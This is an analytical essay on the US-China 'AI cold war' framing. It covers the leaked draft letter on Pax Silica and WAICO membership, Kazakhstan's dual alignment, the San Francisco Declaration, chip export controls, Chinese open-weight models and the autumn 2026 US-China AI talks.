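He and Heeks collect several objections to the phrase "AI cold war", some stronger than others. One is that it exaggerates China's abilities, as American officials once exaggerated Soviet ones when they believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that did not exist. Later events weakened the evidence for this objection, which included a count of 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China, and a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI that ranked China 23rd. Within months of that ranking, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some leading American ones, which suggests that the index was a poor guide to what Chinese developers could do.

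The objection about motives has held up better. American technology companies can use the Chinese threat to argue against regulation and for government contracts. He and Heeks cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who chaired a national commission that warned of the threat and, according to some observers, also sought investment opportunities in Chinese AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But a person can profit from a correct warning, so evidence about motives is a reason to check a claim and doesn't show whether it is false.

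He and Heeks report that the Chinese state also gains from security language. It presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public, and each country's militarised language then reinforces the other's. Hu Qimu, for example, treated an outside threat as a reason for more effort at home when he argued in the Chinese edition of Global Times that American pressure would push China to build a more independent AI industry.

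Critics also fear that the phrase itself discourages joint research and safety agreements, encourages suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent, and puts pressure on other countries to choose sides. The draft letter gives this last fear some support, but it does not show that the phrase caused the policy. Officials worried about minerals and chips might have written the same draft even if nobody had compared the rivalry to the Cold War.

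Finally, a two-power picture leaves out other countries. He and Heeks point out that Japan and South Korea, both close American allies, have been reluctant to fully support export controls against China, and that South Korea's chief presidential adviser on AI wants the country to develop its own systems and offer them to states wary of both powers. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), published before the leak, reports an argument by Diane Coyle, a Cambridge professor of public policy, that such middle powers can avoid being forced into a camp. But the article also notes that the world remained divided between two superpowers during the Cold War even though Britain, France, India and others built their own nuclear weapons.

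He and Heeks conclude that scholars should stop taking the phrase for granted and ask who built the narrative and whose interests it serves. They want more research on how developing countries see the rivalry, which they found largely missing. They also discuss other metaphors, including the space race, because it led to cooperation on the International Space Station. That metaphor fits this case poorly, since China was left out of the station and the Global Times commentator cited its exclusion to argue that American pressure fails.

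Their review is a useful overview of the arguments, but it can't show how common the phrase is in Russia or China. They searched academic databases for the English words and left out work on other rivalries, such as the one between Russia and the United States.

### The Chinese alternative

Beijing has its own expression, "cold war mentality" (冷战思维). He and Heeks note that it has used this to criticise American limits on Chinese companies' access to technology, while rejecting talk of a "new cold war" as a smear. Saying that a cold war is under way implies two sides and puts China in the position of the Soviet Union, whereas "cold war mentality" describes only one side.

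The phrase "cold war mentality" does not seem to appear in any of the Chinese pieces discussed here, though one would expect it in the response to the letter. Lin Jian, China Daily, and Qi and Yin all referred to "zero-sum" thinking instead, and Science and Technology Daily called the American demand "typical tech hegemonism". Other Chinese outlets may well have used the older phrase, and these few articles are not enough to show that editors avoided it.

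Chinese commentators did evoke the Cold War through images. Li Yong spoke of a "digital curtain", People's Daily Online carried the phrase "political iron curtain", and Lin's "bloc confrontation" recalls the two Cold War alliances. Winston Churchill made the iron curtain image famous in 1946 to describe what Moscow had done to Eastern Europe, and the Chinese commentary pointedly applies it to Washington.

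### What was distinctive after all

With these labels set aside, the Chinese coverage stood out mainly for its certainty that the American plan would fail. Doubts about the plan were common elsewhere. China Economic Review called it "something of a gamble" that might push partners toward China, and Stanciuc cited the China analyst Rui Ma, who contrasted one side's use of supply chains as a weapon with the other's promotion of open technology. The Next Web suggested, much as Li Yong had, that Washington was turning to geopolitics because its commercial lead was shrinking. But The Next Web expected hedging to become harder for America's partners, whereas Global Times called the plan "futile" and "doomed to fail".

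The Chinese pieces also gave Pax Silica no credit, whereas Bremmer called the coalition overdue and criticised the letter in the same video. The commentary in Caixin Global, the clearest exception to blaming Washington alone, was by Alicia García-Herrero, a Spanish economist. It shows that a Chinese business publication could print such a view, but it is little evidence of what Chinese journalists thought.

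The Russian news reports are harder to distinguish from coverage elsewhere. Russia's Argumenty Nedeli and Ukraine's InternetUA used the same verb within a day of each other, although their countries are at war. Vedomosti suggested that both powers were dividing the world, and Al Majalla similarly wrote that each was trying to push other countries into its camp.

The Russian reports from RIA, Vesti and Life.ru notably left out WAICO, the Chinese organisation. Brevity does not fully explain the omission, because dev.ua's fairly short report covered WAICO, Kazakhstan's double membership and the main caveats. The Egyptian website El-Taher went beyond the Reuters story and listed some of the countries that had joined WAICO, including Russia, whose membership the short Russian reports did not mention.

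## Was the push futile, and is AI splitting into two blocs?

By early December 2026, nobody could say whether the American push had failed because, as far as is publicly known, Washington had not sent the letter. The forecast of two technology camps had come partly true. The United States was tightening its control over who gets advanced chips, but Chinese models were still spreading, even among American companies.

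### What became of the letter

A week after the leak, the State Department had still not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The letter was still unsent on 7 September, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) ("Pax Silica or WAICO") from Azattyq Asia, the Central Asian service of the US broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. On 10 September, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) reported no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received a demand to choose sides. The State Department does not appear to have sent, published or formally withdrawn the letter since then.

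Kazakhstan may have heard the message anyway. Azattyq Asia, citing the regional news site Cronos.Asia, reports that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana at the end of August and voiced concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The report is second-hand, and the Kazakh reply is unknown. If the report is right, American officials were already making the draft's main point in private, where they could adjust it to each country without producing a document that could leak.

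Washington also had a reason to hold the letter back. In September it announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing, which would have made it awkward to send 35 governments a letter urging them to stay out of a Chinese organisation. But no official has given this reason, and disagreement inside the State Department would explain the delay just as well.

Without a letter, the 35 governments had nothing to answer. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) collected some of the earliest reactions from Central Asia on 26 August. Kazakh officials had said nothing in public about their double membership, but were still agreeing new AI projects with China. In Uzbekistan, which had joined WAICO but not Pax Silica, the presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev told a technology forum that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, that China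 offered much cheaper open ones, and that "we would like to have access to both."

Twelve days after the leak, it was too early to conclude that the push was "falling flat." Khodjaev was expressing a wish rather than refusing a demand, and Uzbekistan had no membership in the American coalition to lose. His speech does show why the demand was unpopular. He wanted different things from the two powers, and neither could easily supply what he wanted from the other.

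It is hard to tell from the membership lists whether the warning had any effect. On 22 October Kazakhstan was still the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The leak may have discouraged other signatories from joining the Chinese body, but Japan, Israel and Australia were never likely to join, so their absence can't be credited to the warning.

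### Kazakhstan keeps signing

Kazakhstan signed two American documents on 25 June, the Pax Silica Declaration and the joint statement on AI opportunity, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). It signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai for the signing, sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference and spoke second, before the UN Secretary-General. He said there that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence."

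The American offer consists mainly of chips. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia processors, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. RUSI also reports that Firebird, an American data centre developer, plans to build a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. The Kazakh AI minister expects it to hold 100,000 graphics processors and cost $10 billion. Google has agreed to run a cloud node in Astana, and the two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published.

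China offers investment, equipment and cheap models. During Tokayev's July visit, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, The Times of Central Asia reports. Some involved Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, and others concerned robotics, AI in cars and the "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, where Firebird plans to install its Nvidia chips. If both sets of plans go ahead, Chinese companies could be working close to some of the most advanced American hardware. An American official could reasonably worry more about that than about Kazakhstan's seat in a governance body in Shanghai.

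After the leak, the government and its companies kept making agreements with both sides and friendly statements about both, as Eurasianet, RUSI and The Times of Central Asia reported.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Towards |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | The two countries' science academies agree to build an AI platform for research | China |
| Around 1 September | Tokayev tells Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to AI is in line with Beijing's | China |
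| 25 September | Scheduled date of an investment forum in Almaty, with AI projects expected | China |
| 2 October | Kazakh companies and Firebird sign an initial agreement on a data centre | United States |
| Early October | Tokayev embraces President Trump's voluntary AI accord with company leaders | United States |

In the Xinhua interview, Tokayev said that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure". The Times of Central Asia notes that nobody has established a connection between this remark and the draft letter, though it sounds like a reply. A month later, Tokayev praised an American initiative. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump’s AI ‘Washington Model’ Global* (2026) reports that he wanted to extend Trump's accord to the rest of the world.

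American diplomats stayed friendly too. In September the US consul general said that relations with Kazakhstan had "never been stronger" (Kemelova, 2026, *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*). The remark is weak evidence because diplomats often talk like this, but it does not suggest that the US was preparing to expel Kazakhstan. By 9 November the double membership was familiar enough for a headline to present it as an asset (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*).

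Kazakhstan's minerals give it some protection. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025, and The Times of Central Asia cites US government figures showing that Kazakhstan supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year. Only Canada supplied more. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so uranium counts as part of the AI supply chain. A Kazakh mining group also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

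Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington-based consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both groups was not a mistake, but that Astana had miscalculated by not expecting Washington to draw a red line. He thought the pressure could easily backfire and that on some questions Kazakhstan would not choose Washington over Beijing. Kazakhstan has not had to choose so far. It has hedged, as a Global Times commentator predicted countries would, but hedging is easy while no one penalizes it for doing so.

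### Why a supply-chain coalition might want exclusive members

The best defence of the American demand is that controls on technology are only as strong as the most careless country that receives it. If Japan and the United States refuse to sell a machine to a Chinese company, but another member buys the same machine and passes it on, Japanese and American firms lose a sale and the Chinese company still gets the machine. This argument appears in neither the Chinese articles nor the quoted parts of the draft.

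Members of such a coalition also have to share information that the people they are guarding against would like to have, such as which buyers they suspect and which controls they are planning. A government that also belongs to a Chinese-led organisation can cause trouble without being disloyal, because it will receive requests from both sides and its partners cannot easily see how it answers them.

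South Korean and Japanese companies give up Chinese customers when their governments follow American controls. They will resent this if another member can receive the coalition's chips and investment and take Chinese money too. A rule against double membership is a crude solution, but it is simple, and every member can see whether the others are following it.

The Times of Central Asia calls Washington's concern "understandable" for similar reasons, since Pax Silica is meant to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue control. It then asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do in WAICO and whether any of it affects specific Pax Silica projects. That is the right question, but the answer isn't clear from public descriptions of WAICO. Training courses and statements of principle wouldn't harm a chip supply chain, but common technical standards that favoured Chinese equipment might.

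Washington has leverage if it wants to enforce the rule. AI chips need replacing every few years, so a country that depends on American chips has to keep buying more. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* cites an analysis that points to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. The UAE then became one of the coalition's most committed members. This is the best evidence against the claim that such pressure is "doomed to fail", although it involved only one company's equipment and the UAE had a lot to gain in return.

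According to the same analysis, the method is poorly suited to Kazakhstan, because the coalition would lose an alternative to Chinese minerals if it expelled the country. That makes the threat less believable, and Tokayev presumably knows this.

Another weakness in the American case is that WAICO membership is a poor guide to the danger the coalition is worried about. Singapore is not a member, yet Washington's November licence rules treated it as a place from which chips might reach China. Inspecting data centres and tracing shipments would address that risk directly, while making Kazakhstan leave WAICO would do nothing to reduce it.

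### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November the United States deepened the coalition without expelling anyone by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other Pax Silica participants. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration is meant to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

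The list contains all seven countries that launched Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Kazakhstan and more than half of the coalition's other members are missing. It is unclear from the list alone whether Washington left them out or they declined. But none of the ten belonged to WAICO when RUSI checked in October, so by choosing willing partners instead of disciplining reluctant ones, the United States now has a smaller group with the exclusivity proposed in the draft letter for the whole coalition.

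India's signature fits the Chinese forecast least well. India has a long tradition of avoiding alliances, and at the 2025 Paris summit it backed an AI declaration that Washington rejected. Yet it joined an agreement that Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* presents as part of the competition with China. India's long-standing disputes with China no doubt gave it reasons of its own to sign. The Chinese experts hardly considered that governments could have their own reasons for moving closer to Washington.

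The agreement may still amount to little, since working groups are easy to set up. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points to open questions about how Washington would finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Singapore signed the declaration in the same month that Washington began requiring licences for advanced chip exports to it, so even membership of the inner group did not exempt it.

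Science and Technology Daily, which had attacked the draft letter in August, answered the declaration twice in two days. On 25 November, its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of "blockading the AI supply chain". "Small circle" is a fair description of ten countries, but "blockading" is wrong, at least for now, because the declaration restricted no trade.

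Science and Technology Daily had published the longer reply a day earlier. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* repeats the foreign ministry's view that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs over it. The article also argues that the industry is too international for politics to break up, since a mature AI system may combine North American algorithms, East Asian manufacturing, European expertise in governance and uses developed in emerging markets.

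They cite more outside evidence than the August commentaries did, though it varies in quality:

- **A Spanish think tank.** The Elcano Royal Institute described Pax Silica as a set of principles "still without an implementation mechanism". That was in January. The five working groups are at least an attempt at such a mechanism, so the quotation was out of date by November.
- **An Associated Press report.** In June the agency reported that US export controls had helped China's chipmakers grow and had weakened Nvidia's position in China. This is good evidence that controls have a cost for the United States. It doesn't show that they fail, because the controls were also meant to limit what Chinese developers could do in the meantime.
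- **An American think tank.** The Center for Strategic and International Studies found in September that many middle powers were not choosing sides in the debate on AI regulation but were "joining everything". This is the most useful citation, since it almost exactly contradicts the draft letter's "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

The American think tank's finding is about regulation, where joining several bodies has little downside. Choosing a chip supplier is different because the United States can refuse to sell.

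### Chips can be fenced off, models leak

Alicia García-Herrero's commentary in Caixin Global was more precise than any of the August forecasts about where in the technology a break could hold. Its subtitle says that policy can ring-fence hardware but that porous software makes a clean break "both technically and strategically impossible".

Caixin's AI-generated digest of the article gives the reasoning. The internet and the telephone network have split on the surface, for example through China's Great Firewall, but their underlying networks have stayed connected because a network becomes more valuable as more people can reach each other on it. AI need not follow that pattern. Advanced chips, the lithography machines that print them and the fast memory beside them come from a few suppliers, and governments can count these goods and stop them at a border. But once a company has released a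 model's weights, nobody can recall them, and enforcing a ban would mean policing every developer who might have a copy. Developers can also train a cheap model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, which leaves almost no trace.

So García-Herrero expects AI hardware to split into two blocs, with some software still crossing between them. Europe and Singapore face hard choices under this split. Europe has some leverage through the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, but according to the digest, Europe is giving up that leverage.

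The evidence on hardware mostly supports García-Herrero. Kazakhstan's supercomputer waited for a licence, G42 removed Huawei equipment, and November's licence requirement extended American control to buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil. The coalition also includes or works with many of the essential suppliers. One is Taiwan, whose advanced chips no other source could quickly replace. Azattyq Asia lists Taiwan as an observer in Pax Silica and puts its share of the world's most advanced semiconductors at over 90%.

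But the chip controls have gaps. Washington's worry about diversion through countries such as Singapore suggests that chips are hard to track. China can also restrict exports of its own. It produced about 270,000 tonnes of rare-earth minerals in 2025, almost 70% of the world total and more than five times the American output, according to Azattyq Asia. Until other mines and refineries open, Pax Silica's supply chain will still start partly in China. In hardware, then, each side still needs something that the other controls.

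The Associated Press reported that American controls have encouraged China to make its own chips. If Chinese companies succeed, there will be two chip industries, and Li Yong's fear of separate systems will have partly come true.

The evidence on software is even clearer. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs considered this a security risk and thought removing the models later would take years.

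If American companies choose Chinese models while their government tries to build a rival bloc, it is hard to see how Washington could persuade Uzbekistan to avoid them. Companies choose these models partly for their quality. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers therefore has a good commercial reason to pick the Chinese one.

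Software also crosses in the other direction. Kazakhstan built its language models on Meta's published weights, and it needed an export licence for the chips but not for the weights.

García-Herrero may underestimate how far governments can restrict the use of software, even if they can't stop people from copying it. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress or the administration adopted this, large American companies with government business might drop the models everywhere for simplicity. Startups could keep using them, so the split would be between kinds of customer within the same country.

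Serving a large model to millions of users takes many advanced chips, so a government that controls the chips has some control over what people can do with a model they downloaded for free. Downloaded models also become outdated quickly, so users abroad need Chinese developers to keep releasing new ones.

### Will China's models stay open?

Chinese officials and newspapers described their side as open to everyone, and Li Yong called Chinese AI a "global public good". But Reuters reported on 14 August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) repeated this four days later, and Azattyq Asia did so in September. Their wording is so similar to Reuters' that they probably had no other source, so they add little confirmation.

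Even so, the idea is believable. A powerful model can help foreign companies compete and foreign armies plan, so once China's technology is good enough, China has the same reasons as the United States to keep the best of it at home. Open weights are a sensible policy for a country that is slightly behind and wants customers. If Chinese developers took the lead, they would lose more by giving everything away.

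Nothing so drastic had happened by December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in the world, was still available to download, so any limits had not reached it. Judging by actual releases, China's claim of openness holds up well, and its record is better than America's. In August The Times of Central Asia quoted a complaint that the American side was "moving away from open source", and the best American models are closed. Amazon's Ergo shows that not every American company has moved that way.

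The claim is weaker as a promise. In its November article, Science and Technology Daily states that China will not "shut its doors" and, in the same sentence, that it will not surrender control over critical technologies. The context is self-reliance under American pressure, but a government could quote the second half to justify keeping its best models at home. WAICO's open membership would not prevent this, since a country can belong to the organisation without having access to China's newest models.

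### The cold war analogy and the autumn talks

Azattyq Asia reports that maps of a "new Cold War" circulated online in August, showing Pax Silica countries in blue and WAICO countries in red. Within weeks, the leaders of the two supposed camps were negotiating. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

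Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) compared the two versions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

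Talks like these are compatible with a cold war over AI, because the original Cold War had them too. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, but their rivalry lasted almost two more decades. Governments want an incident channel when they distrust each other and fear an accident. The talks do count against a stronger version of the analogy, in which the two sides are too hostile to cooperate on safety at all. They also weaken Zhou Mi's complaint that forcing countries to choose would get in the way of managing AI's risks, since the two most important countries began discussing those risks anyway. Whether the talks achieve anything depends on details that neither side has published.

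In November, while the presidents spoke of guardrails, American officials were extending chip licences and signing the San Francisco Declaration. This is also consistent with the Soviet comparison, since the superpowers negotiated and armed at the same time.

It fits the trade in technology less well. The United States bought chromium and other strategic minerals from the Soviet Union, but American businesses did not run on Soviet software. Today an American startup can build its product on a Chinese model, and a Kazakh data centre park can sign up investors from both countries. The August map does not show these mixed ties. It colours Uzbekistan red because the country signed the WAICO agreement, but the Uzbek president's adviser wants to buy American chips.
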